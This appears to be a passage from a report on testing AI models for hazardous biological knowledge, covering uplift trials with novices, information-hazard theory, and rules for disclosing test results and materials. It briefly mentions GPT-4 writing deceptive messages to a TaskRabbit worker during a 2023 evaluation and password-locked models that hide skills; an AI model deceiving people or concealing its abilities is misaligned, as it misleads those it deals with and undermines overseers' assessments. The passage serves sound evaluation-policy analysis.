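People can often recover from an error if they find out about it quickly. In the ABC-Bench robot runs, the model received an error message identifying what was wrong with its program. A novice whose cells are dying has much less information about what went wrong, and may not notice until days after the mistake.

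The models might also have given better advice if the novices had known how to ask. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, so the questions include the relevant details and use the right terms. A novice in a laboratory may leave out an important fact or fail to recognise a poor answer. About 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

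The study of novices at a computer partly supports this explanation. Its participants scored below the models even though experts had written the questions for them, so they must have lost marks by choosing badly among answers or overruling good ones. The laboratory evidence is less clear. People who used models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. More advice may not have helped, or people who were struggling may have asked for more of it.

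Finally, the gap may be smaller than it looks. The laboratory trial's intervals are wide, and its main measure counted only participants who completed all three core tasks. Its conditions also differed from an attacker's. Participants had a working laboratory, a supply of materials and separate, simplified tasks, which made success easier, but they could not study the tasks between sessions or ask anyone for help. The 5.2% and 6.6% success rates are therefore not estimates of an attacker's chance of making a virus.

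A future trial could help separate these explanations by adding a group that can send written questions to an experienced biologist. If that group did much better than the group with models, that would mean written advice can help novices, and that the problem is the models' advice or how novices obtain it. If it did no better, improving the models' written advice would probably make little difference.

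The explanations also lead to different predictions about newer models. A more accurate model should give less bad advice, and it might prompt a novice for missing details. It would help less with a lack of manual skill, unless it could demonstrate a technique or control a machine that does the work. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of their trial. They warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with models connected to specialised tools.

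Repeating the trial for each new model would be expensive, but the cost depends heavily on the task. To have a 95% chance of detecting a 1.42-fold uplift, researchers would need about 2,100 people in each group if 6.6% of novices succeeded without a model, but only about 190 if 40% did. A task that many novices can finish therefore gives a much more precise estimate for the same money, but it is less like the difficult work the trial is meant to represent.

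## Arguments for and against publishing test materials

Everyone who tests for hazardous knowledge has to decide how much to release. Publishing everything may help an attacker, but if testers publish nothing, the public has to trust a claim that governments and companies will act on without being able to check it. Even results can contain sensitive information. The eight-week laboratory trial used only harmless materials, but readers can learn from its published results which tasks most novices fail.

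### How true information can cause harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) is the source of much of the vocabulary for this problem. It distinguishes a *data hazard*, the risk from specific details such as a blueprint, from an *idea hazard*, the risk from a general idea that a capable person could develop without the details. A test of hazardous knowledge can contain both, since the answer key is mostly data and a question can convey an idea even without its answer.

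Bostrom also explains why facts that are already public can create an attention hazard. There are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for one that suits him. Anyone who points out the most promising ones shortens the search, so the better defenders identify their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy. This is awkward for test designers, because a good threat model lists the most promising ways to do harm.

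Clumsy secrecy can attract attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. SecureBio took a small risk of this sort when it announced that almost any model will discuss one dangerous subject but did not name it.

Bostrom catalogues harms without estimating how common they are or weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so a tester cannot decide from his paper whether to publish. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, find no clear line between safe and dangerous biological information, partly because the danger depends on who might use it. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, sharing easy facts adds little risk because they probably know them already. But even an easy fact could help some attackers overcome an obstacle if the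 likely attackers are many and unskilled.

One argument is that publishing a piece of the knowledge needed for a dangerous project helps attackers less if they still lack many other pieces, and helps them most if that piece was the hardest to find. Test designers look for steps at which attackers now fail, so the most informative questions for testing a model may also be the most harmful to publish with answers.

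Secrecy can also do damage. In 2013, researchers reported what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. The journal let them withhold the genetic sequence until a treatment existed, but this also limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the one about antitoxins. A mistaken alarm about an AI model could last just as long if nobody outside the company could examine the test.

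Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to consider these risks before they start the work. In 2011 a virologist presented controversial bird flu research at a conference before a US advisory board recommended against publishing it. A public argument over secrecy at that stage tells attackers which work experts consider dangerous. A test designer can avoid much of this problem by deciding what to release before anyone writes the questions.

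### When disclosure helps defenders more

People who favour openness often point to computer security, where researchers commonly publish a flaw after giving the software's maker time to fix it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accept that this practice usually works for software. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, many programs update themselves over the internet, and attackers might well have found the flaw anyway.

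Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so knowing how to make one helps an attacker more than a doctor. Nuclear engineering is the extreme case, since the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build better shelters against a nuclear attack.

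Shevlane and Dafoe would judge a particular release by asking whether attackers could obtain the information anyway and whether they could use it. They would ask the same questions about defenders, along with how many more people would work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to put in place everywhere.

The case for publishing a biology test that exposes a dangerous ability in an AI model may depend on whether the developer can still add safeguards. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can add a filter that protects every user at once. By July 2026, a filter of this kind accounted for nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals. If people have already downloaded the model's weights, nobody can recall them. Publishing a test result could therefore do more good than harm for a hosted model, but more harm than good for a downloadable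 one.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing software flaws. They wrote mainly about programs that generate convincing text and deliberately left out other benefits of publication, such as faster science and more accountable companies. A tester deciding whether to publish would have to weigh those benefits too.

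Different parts of a release help different people. A paper that explains an insight is most useful to skilled readers, who can work out the rest, while code and ready-made tools help people with less skill. Testers can therefore publish an account of their method and withhold the software that would let anyone apply it.

### What testers produce

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists the hazards that testing itself creates. The paper covers every kind of large-scale danger from AI, but the list fits biology well. It identifies four kinds of sensitive material. For each, the table compares the danger of releasing it with what outsiders lose if the tester withholds it.

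| Material | Danger of releasing it | Cost of withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Results | They may show that a new kind of weapon is possible and encourage investment in it | Outsiders cannot judge the developer's claims |
| Question sets and other datasets | Someone could train a model on them | Outsiders cannot find faulty questions or wrong answers |
| Elicitation techniques | Someone could use them to draw the same ability out of a similar model | Other testers may underestimate their own models |
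| Purposely trained models | They give users a dangerous ability ready-made | Other researchers cannot repeat the experiment |

The more surprising a result is, the more dangerous it is to publish. Shevlane and colleagues repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. By the same reasoning, people learned more from the news when the first model outscored virologists than when the twentieth did.

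They urge particular caution about publishing elicitation techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. Publishing a technique that any competent person would try first reveals little. They make a similar distinction for trained models. Further training may only follow a standard recipe, but producing a dangerous ability may itself be a research achievement. They compare this to "gain-of-function" experiments, in which virologists give a virus new abilities. The studies of password-locked models avoided this hazard by hiding ordinary skills such as programming.

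Sharing results before release can also put pressure on competitors, because a developer that sees a rival's scores may realise it is falling behind and cut its safety work to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that developers tell one another promptly about models that behave in unintended ways. For dangerous abilities, developers would report only that a model had passed a high threshold, and leave the details until after release. Limiting what competitors see does not require withholding information from regulators, and the same paper recommends that developers share their risk assessments with outsiders such as auditors and regulators before release.

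Publishing a test can also make its results unreliable. The questions may enter a model's training data by accident, or a developer might train on them deliberately to cheat, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests. Even a developer that never trains on the questions may keep changing its methods until a model passes, which can produce a model that does better on the test without being safer. Shevlane and colleagues therefore advise testers to keep some tests private.

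The last hazard is harm during the test. In a 2023 evaluation, testers had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was far more serious. Keeping test materials secret does nothing to prevent such accidents, and it may stop other testers from learning how to avoid them.

### The case for openness

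Claims about dangerous models can lead to laws, so people who would be subject to them have good reason to ask for the evidence. In *Propaganda or Science*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) followed up every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on powerful models that anyone can download, and concluded that none gave good evidence for the paper's position. The best were statements by Anthropic, which relied on data that nobody outside the company could see. The rest ultimately depended on one experiment without a control group.

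Commenters on *Propaganda or Science* objected that the policy paper had not claimed existing models were too dangerous to release. They said it had recommended that developers assess future models and hold back any whose risks outweighed their benefits. 1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but replied that the paper's policy proposals were for the present.

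A commenter who worked at SecureBio agreed that none of the cited papers showed that current models increased the risk, but said that biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to share, and that their views make little sense to anyone who ignores this. The commenter admitted that a researcher who misinterprets a secret example is still wrong. Another participant answered that an organisation seeking laws based on secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" and should pay trusted critics to examine its reasoning.

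Researchers can have good reason to keep some details of a study secret, but they should still include a control group. The experiment's designers could have asked a second group to do the same work with only a search engine, and reported the difference without revealing anything about pathogens. Many of the facts needed to judge a study are similarly safe to publish, including the number of participants, the comparison and the margin of error.

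Published studies often omit facts that would be harmless to release, such as the number of participants and whether the result was statistically significant. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) reviewed the published evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and found four studies of whether language models help people plan a biological attack. One tested nine to 12 students and did not compare the models with the internet. RAND tested 45 people and OpenAI tested 100, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without stating how many people took part or whether the difference could have been due to chance. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, was involved in three of the four studies.

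Peppin and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about the models of the time, but insisted that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. They called for research on the whole risk chain, because access to information is only an early part of it.

Peppin and colleagues' criticism of the early studies is more convincing than their reassurance. A study of 45 people that finds no significant benefit may be too small to detect one. In the 2026 studies, newer models helped novices a great deal on computer-based tasks but gave no clear benefit on the core laboratory tasks, which supports the call to look beyond information. But the advice to concentrate on models built specifically for biology looks weaker now that general-purpose models outscore virologists.

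A closed test also gives its owner an advantage in arguments about it. Critics cannot search the questions for flaws, such as the correct answer often being the longest option in WMDP, and the owner decides which results to announce.

Commercial interests make this worse. Anthropic sells access to its models but doesn't release their weights, so rules against downloadable models could help it. Critics can have commercial interests too. Several of Peppin's co-authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which also develop models. These interests don't show that either side is wrong, but they do mean that readers need enough detail to check a claim without having to trust whoever makes it.

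### How much is already public

Hiding a test question may achieve little if the dangerous information is already in open scientific papers. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much of this information such papers contain. They collected 52,713 biology papers posted on the preprint site bioRxiv in 2024 and 2025. Software searched the titles and abstracts for words from official lists of dangerous agents and research methods, which left 2,361 papers. GPT-4.1 then scored the 1,000 most recent of these three times, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria, and the researchers flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

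They flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers, or 23.2%. That rate doesn't apply to new biology papers as a whole, because the keyword search had already discarded more than 95% of them. If the 1,000 were typical of the 2,361 that passed the search, about 550 papers would qualify, or roughly 1% of the whole collection.

A flag also does not mean that a paper is dangerous. One criterion is whether the research involves a pathogen that could plausibly cause a pandemic, so an ordinary study of how to treat infections with that pathogen might meet it. Sharma and colleagues state that they measured whether information related to dual-use research was present, not whether anyone could use it to cause harm.

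The scores are also unreliable. Experts did not check them on a large scale. When GPT-4.1 scored the same papers again, its answers on only eight of the 17 criteria were consistent enough to support even exploratory conclusions. The screened papers averaged 1.16 when scored by GPT-4.1 and 0.19 when scored by gpt-oss-120b, so the number of flagged papers depends heavily on which model does the scoring. The paper's tables also give different names to the same numbered criterion. However, the method covered only titles and abstracts, and any sensitive detail is more likely to be in the full text.

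The study gives some support to the claim that much related knowledge is public, but in a question set, experts have also selected the topics and checked the answers. Someone who reads 20 abstracts an hour would need about 2,600 hours to read the whole collection, but only about 27 hours to read a list of 550. A reader with such a list would save months of work, even without learning anything secret.

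### Counting only the added harm

A decision about publication should depend on how much publishing would increase the chance of misuse, which can be very different from how dangerous the topic is. Suppose a notorious technique has a 1% chance of being misused in the next ten years, and publishing a question about it would raise this to 1.01%. Publishing a question about an obscure technique might raise its chance from 0.001% to 0.1%. The notorious technique would still be more likely to be misused, but publishing the question about the obscure one would add about ten times as much risk.

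For a single attacker, the added chance that he ends up with information he can use is

added chance = A × (1 − K),

where A is the chance that he could use the information if he had it, and K is the chance that an attacker able to use it would get it some other way. The table shows this with invented figures.

| Attacker | Could use it (A) | Would get it anyway (K) | Added chance |
|---|---|---|---|
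| Novice | 2% | 5% | 1.9% |
| Trained biologist | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| State weapons programme | 95% | 95% | 4.8% |

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a piece of knowledge but not to discover it, a range of capability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". They warn against looking only at the most capable attackers, whom publication hardly helps, because there may be many others with fewer resources.

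AI models could move this zone towards people with less skill. Suppose a model that explains technical documents raises the novice's chance of using the information from 2% to 20%. The model may also help him find it elsewhere, so K might rise to 60%. Publication would then add 8 percentage points to his chance of using the information, about four times as much as before. A release decision that was reasonable in 2020 may therefore need to be reviewed.

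Researchers disagree about what to discount when judging the harm a publication could do. Lewis and colleagues define highly hazardous information as information that adds significantly to the harm people could do with what is already widely available. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that it matters whether attackers could discover something themselves. But they reject the excuses that another scientist will soon publish it or that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They say researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

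If 20 papers each contain a different twentieth of a dangerous procedure, every team can truthfully claim that its own paper adds little, yet together the papers contain the whole procedure. Similarly, if ten teams each expect the others to release a dataset, all ten may release one even though none wanted the data public.

Past and future publications probably deserve different treatment when a team estimates how much risk its paper adds. The team can reasonably subtract the risk from information that is already widely available, because nobody can withdraw it. But future papers depend on decisions that scientists make now, and a team that subtracts their risk too is assuming that everyone else will publish irresponsibly. Small additions to risk still need watching, because a team that compares its paper only with last year's literature will miss how far the field has moved in ten years.

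### When many people decide

The risk that a hazardous dataset is wrongly published depends on how many groups can publish it, as well as on their judgement. Suppose ten research groups have the same dataset, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. One release makes the dataset public even if the other nine groups withhold it. If the groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

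The ten groups could agree to publish test materials only if most of them were in favour. If each group had a 5% chance of wrongly favouring publication, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least six making this mistake would be about three in a million. But their errors will seldom be independent. If all ten relied on the same adviser, the majority would be wrong 5% of the time, as often as a single group.

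Giving every reviewer a veto can block too much good research. Suppose a safe and useful study goes to ten reviewers, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting. If one objection is enough to stop the study, they will block it about 40% of the time. Wrongly blocking a study is less serious than wrongly publishing one, because scientists can revise and resubmit a blocked paper but can't recall a published dataset. Even so, a field that wrongly blocked 40% of its good safety research would know much less about the dangers it was trying to prevent.

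Requiring two objections would reduce the share of good studies wrongly blocked from 40% to about 9%. If most reviewers can recognise a real danger, this rule would let very few bad studies through. But only one specialist on the panel may recognise some dangers, and the others would then outvote that person. An editor could guard against this by letting a single reviewer block a paper if they give specific reasons that another expert can examine.

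Twist Bioscience, which manufactures DNA, and Microsoft studied weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders. They published a report only after long discussion of the risks. James Diggans of Twist describes the process in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), the proceedings of a workshop. He says reviewers' opinions varied widely and reflected how much risk each person was willing to tolerate. The most cautious reviewers could have an outsized influence, he says, because authors keep removing information until every reviewer is satisfied.

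This is a milder form of veto, since the report did appear, but it has the same bias. If ten reviewers each ask for different cuts and the authors make them all, the published version may be more restricted than any single reviewer wanted. Readers can't tell from Diggans's account whether the cuts went too far in this case, and the most cautious reviewers may have been right.

Nick Sofroniew's company, EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein-design models, got outside experts to agree more easily, according to the National Academies' account. It asked them to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks rather than imagined ones. These instructions may have helped, but the company had also removed millions of viral sequences from the training data of its ESM3 model, so the experts may have had less to disagree about. Telling reviewers to ignore hypothetical risks also makes agreement easier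 by excluding some of the dangers that a review ought to catch.

Reviewers in this field rarely learn whether they judged a hazard correctly. Diggans notes that nobody can make the proteins in question to see whether they would work as weapons. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) likewise advises anyone who finds a weakness in screening to demonstrate it with as few steps as possible towards a real hazard. This advice is sound, but it means that editors cannot learn from past cases whether cautious or relaxed reviewers had better judgement. Diggans therefore wants the field to agree on a shared vocabulary and more formal norms for what counts as a significant information hazard.

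## Rules and practice for releasing results and materials

Several groups have written the kind of norms Diggans wanted, and most of these norms are voluntary. The groups largely agree that the public should learn what a test measured and roughly how the model did, and that few people should see answer keys or working ways to exploit a model. They differ most over how much testers should reveal about how they drew out a model's abilities.

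### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, sorts 18 kinds of information into three tiers by who may see it. The first is public. The second is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers. The third is for people who have to deal with the danger themselves, usually the model's developer. For eight of the 18 kinds, the right tier may depend on the test results.

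| Tier | Usual contents | Contents that may move, depending on the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Research question; scientific field; outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; limitations of the study | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation; outline of how testers enhanced the model |
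| 3. Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific weaknesses of a model |

Even for a closed test, testers should publish one example question with the hazardous details removed. In a baking test, the question might read: "A baker adds [ingredient] to the dough at [stage] and the crust cracks. What went wrong?" Readers would see the kind of problem in the test without learning the ingredient. The main findings include the model's accuracy, the human baseline, and the overall level of risk before and after safeguards.

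The third tier includes training data that makes a model better at a biology test. Developers may still announce that they left out a subject such as virology.

The Frontier Model Forum's rules for naming a model are not quite consistent. In one part of its brief, the Forum would name any model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help. In another, it would withhold the name of a model with an exploitable weakness that could significantly increase the risk. Both rules apply to a popular chatbot with such a weakness. The Forum suggests wider sharing once the developer has fixed the problem or after a set time, such as 12 months. That works for a hosted model, but if people have downloaded the weights, the weakness could still be there after 12 months.

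Withholding example tasks can also reveal a test result. Suppose one model in five is dangerous, and a developer publishes examples for every safe model and for no dangerous one. Readers can then infer that any model without examples is dangerous. If the developer also withheld examples for a quarter of its safe models, a model without examples would have only a 50% chance of being dangerous. This matters little if the developer announces the overall level of risk anyway, but it is a good reason to decide on routine omissions before the results arrive.

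The brief records a disagreement about publishing elicitation methods, which it calls model enhancements. Many experts wanted developers to publish them because readers need them to interpret a score and other testers need them to reproduce it. Others feared that publication would help attackers, and there was too little agreement to put the methods in the public tier. As a compromise, developers might publish the hours they spent and general principles, such as whether the model could use tools.

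Hours spent testing are a poor measure of how well testers did, as the mistakes in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game showed. A developer could give better evidence by trying its method on a harmless password-locked model and publishing the share of the hidden skill that the method recovered. The result would reveal nothing about biology to an attacker, though it would not prove that the method works equally well for biological knowledge.

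The Frontier Model Forum's members are AI developers, so the companies being tested helped decide what the public should see. Their brief still sets a higher standard than many companies have met in practice.

### When a developer claims that a model is safe

Some experts would require more openness in every category when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. An attacker gains little from reading how testers failed to get help from a model, so the details are less hazardous than those of a successful attempt.

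One success can show that a model is able to do a hazardous task, but one failure can't show that it is unable to. The model might have succeeded with different prompts, better tools, further training or more attempts. Evaluators who report a low score therefore need to describe these conditions, so that readers can judge how much reassurance the score gives.

A developer benefits from a finding that its model is safe, because it can then release the model with fewer restrictions. One success by the model, confirmed by a trusted outsider, may be enough to support a claim that it is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may then publish little more than the overall level of risk.

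This argument has limits, because an answer key is just as hazardous after a model fails as after it passes, and a technique that fails on this year's model may work on next year's. Claims of danger also need some public evidence. The case for extra disclosure is therefore strongest for the scores, the comparison group and the testers' effort, and weakest for the questions and answers.

### RAND's procedure for a single project

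The tiers apply to categories of information, but a researcher also has to decide about a particular dataset. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025), in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, describe a procedure for doing this at RAND's Meselson Center, which studies biological threats. It has five steps:

1. While writing the proposal, the lead researcher fills in a form of ten questions, which takes less than half an hour. The questions cover what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it, how bad the harm might be, and what benefits society would lose if nobody did or published the work. A researcher who expects no hazard can skip the detailed questions about it.
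2. The centre's leadership approves the project, asks for changes or stops it. In difficult cases it can call on a review board that includes outside experts.
3. Within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through, the team answers another 16 questions. It rates the likelihood of harm and its consequences on scales from 1 to 5.
4. The team averages the ratings, converts the averages to "anchored" scores and looks up the result in a grid of five rows and five columns. The grid assigns the project to one of four risk groups.
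5. Before publication, the team completes both forms again. The leadership compares the answers with the earlier ones, and decides with the team what to release.

| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share the results only with selected people who need them |
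| Critical | Do not do the research |

Suppose a team plans a test of 200 questions, with answers, on why sourdough starters die, to find out whether chatbots can help bakers rescue them. A spiteful baker could also use the answer key to ruin a rival's starter. On the first form, the team says that the project may create a hazard. It lists who is likely to misuse the answers and estimates that a victim would lose a few days' bread. The team proposes to publish the questions without the answers, and the leadership approves.

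By the eighth week, the bakers on the team have written 20 questions about a cause of failure that no book mentions. The team rates the four likelihood questions 2, 3, 3 and 4 (average 3) and the four consequence questions 1, 2, 2 and 3 (average 2). If the anchored scores are also 3 and 2, the project falls into the intermediate group, so the team publishes the chatbots' scores, the bakers' scores and 180 of the questions, but withholds the other 20 and the whole answer key.

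The final review could change this decision. If one chatbot answered nearly all of the 20 sensitive questions correctly, anyone could get the information by asking it. Withholding the answers would then offer less protection, but naming the chatbot would tell a spiteful baker where to look. Before publishing that result, the team should warn the chatbot's developer.

The procedure's great advantage is that it makes researchers think about release before they have anything to release, but its scoring is less convincing. Ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as four ratings of 2, so the average can hide one alarming answer. The lowest likelihood score combines two bands from a US intelligence standard and covers every chance up to 20%. A project with a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe therefore gets the same likelihood score as one with a 1% chance, although its expected harm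 is a hundred times smaller.

Atanda and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend calculating the expected harm directly when an event is unlikely but very serious. Most of the important cases involving hazardous knowledge about pandemics fit that description, so the grid is more useful for quickly sorting ordinary projects than for deciding about the most worrying ones.

The advice to publish "without methodology" also needs care when applied to AI tests. In a laboratory study the method may be the dangerous part, but in an AI test it includes usually harmless details that readers need, such as the number of questions and the choice of comparison group.

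The team tried out the questions in a tabletop exercise and on RAND projects, but the working paper includes no measure of whether the questions improved decisions. The review board only advises, so the organisation that wants to publish also makes the final decision.

### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark results in system cards and similar documents. The checklist sets out what a good report contains, which the tiers and RAND's procedure do not fully specify. The team consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. An assessor gives a report one point for each criterion it fully meets, half a point if it meets only the minimum, and none otherwise.

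The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which threat model the test informs, which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and one example question with an answer.
- **Construction and grading:** the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, who or what graded the replies, and how often graders agreed.
- **Elicitation:** the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and training that testers used.
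- **Model performance:** average or best scores, the margin of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions.
- **Baselines:** how many people took the test, their qualifications and their scores, or a reason for having no human comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, expected future performance, the time allowed for studying the results before release, and any notable disagreements.

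A report should give all this in one document, so readers don't have to search for a human baseline in another paper. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for describing a useless test well.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting a model's best score as well as its average in most cases, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. But even a rare answer is likely to appear if testers try often enough, so readers need to know the number of attempts to interpret the best score.

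For sensitive details, McCaslin and colleagues propose *attestation*. The developer shows the details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which provides a statement for the report about what it has seen. This could largely settle the dispute over elicitation methods, since an expert would check the methods and the public would learn the expert's conclusion. But a statement that the body received the methods would be much weaker evidence than a statement that it tried to improve on them and could not.

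### How three reports measured up

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three auditors had helped write the standard. For most tests, two of them worked separately, and then the whole group settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

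The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another. The Claude report met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and the Gemini report at most five of 19. Yet a developer that copied the best practice in each report would have at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria. Much of the missing information was therefore of a kind that a competitor had already published without apparent difficulty.

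None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, described elicitation in full, or stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion. The report on Claude, for instance, included a closed test of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans.

Leaving out a detail about a test's format could also mislead readers. In the o3 report, both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59% on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader who saw only the first result would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because it was published after the o3 report.

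The Gemini report had no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more. As Reed and colleagues disclose, part of this comparison is unfair because the virologists took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

The audit is a fair guide to what was missing in early 2025, but it does not show that companies ignored the standard, because the standard came out in August, after all three reports. The audit covers only benchmarks, so it does not assess how companies described trials with people.

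### Laws, conferences and research policy

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

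Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risk. They also publish a summary if the public needs one to assess or reduce the risk, but may leave out anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

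The main difference is that under the code a regulator receives the fuller report, while under the Californian law the developer keeps it, and perhaps nobody outside the company will ever compare it with the public version. Attestation would add an independent reader before release. Neither the law nor the code requires as much public detail about individual biology tests as STREAM does, so a company could comply with a fairly general summary.

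Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires independent audits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of AI companies, lists the law alongside SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Its expert reviewers warn that such laws will matter only if governments enforce them rigorously. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has also drafted voluntary guidance on managing the misuse of AI models.

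Academic conferences developed their rules mainly to make research reproducible. In 2019 NeurIPS, a leading conference on machine learning, introduced a checklist on which authors describe their data, code and experiments clearly. On the current checklist, authors also describe the safeguards they have adopted before releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Preventing misuse can conflict with making research reproducible. A researcher who withholds the questions from a biology test can explain why, but reviewers then have less to check.

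Older rules for dual-use biology do not fully cover tests of AI models for hazardous knowledge. The US definition of "dual-use research of concern" includes research that could produce dangerous information as well as dangerous organisms, but the policies concentrate on listed pathogens and specific experimental outcomes. The government's review process applies only to research with federal funding, so it does not cover a company that pays experts to write questions about virology. Atanda and colleagues wrote their own procedure partly because RAND's work on AI did not fit these rules.

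The policies have also changed repeatedly, so they do not give test designers a stable standard. The government issued a broader policy in May 2024, and a year later the president ordered officials to revise or replace it.

A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would restrict a narrow band of pathogen data used to train AI models. It also matters for tests, because if a question set draws on restricted data, publishing the answers could release part of what the restriction was meant to protect. Owners of such tests would therefore need to apply the same conditions to their answer keys.

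A narrow restriction is appealing because most biologists could continue to share data as before. Someone would still have to decide where the restriction begins, and experts who disagree about individual test questions will probably disagree about that too. Restrictions would work better on new data than on data that thousands of people have already copied.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

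In 2026, some developers reported much more than the minimum. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gave the number of participants in its trial and the graders' scores, and outside bodies also tested the model. But the trial had no comparison group, and the card did not make clear how high a score would have changed the company's decision. Stating this is one of the criteria that no report met in 2025.

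When a report leaves out details, it is good practice to explain how the omission affects the conclusion. Reflection's report on Beam gave the number of questions in SecureBio's tests, the experts' scores and the number of runs. It also disclosed the deliberate gaps in its marking scheme, so readers know that full marks don't prove a plan is complete.

The Future of Life Institute compared nine companies more broadly, using evidence up to June 2026. Its reviewers graded the companies' risk assessment, including how openly they described elicitation, whether they ran uplift trials and how far they let outsiders test their models.

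| Company | Grade for risk assessment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | C+ |
| Meta | D+ |
| xAI | D- |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | F |

The reviewers credited Anthropic with strong elicitation and OpenAI with a broad set of tests and varied outside testers. They also told Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make the thresholds in their safety frameworks quantitative or measurable. This suggests that a gap Reed and colleagues found in 2025 remained a year later.

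The grades are only a rough guide to how much companies disclose about biology, because they cover all dangerous capabilities and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute also has to rely largely on what companies publish, and acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A separate grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's own survey.

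Both the audit and the index miss tests that companies don't disclose. A developer that ran ten tests and reported only the seven with reassuring results could describe each one accurately and still mislead readers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI tests, proposes that testers explain how they handle unreported results, who received the results and when, and how they balance openness against the risk of misuse. It also suggests publishing a hash of a confidential test plan. If the developer later shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor can confirm that nobody changed the thresholds after seeing the scores.

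### Rules for outside testers

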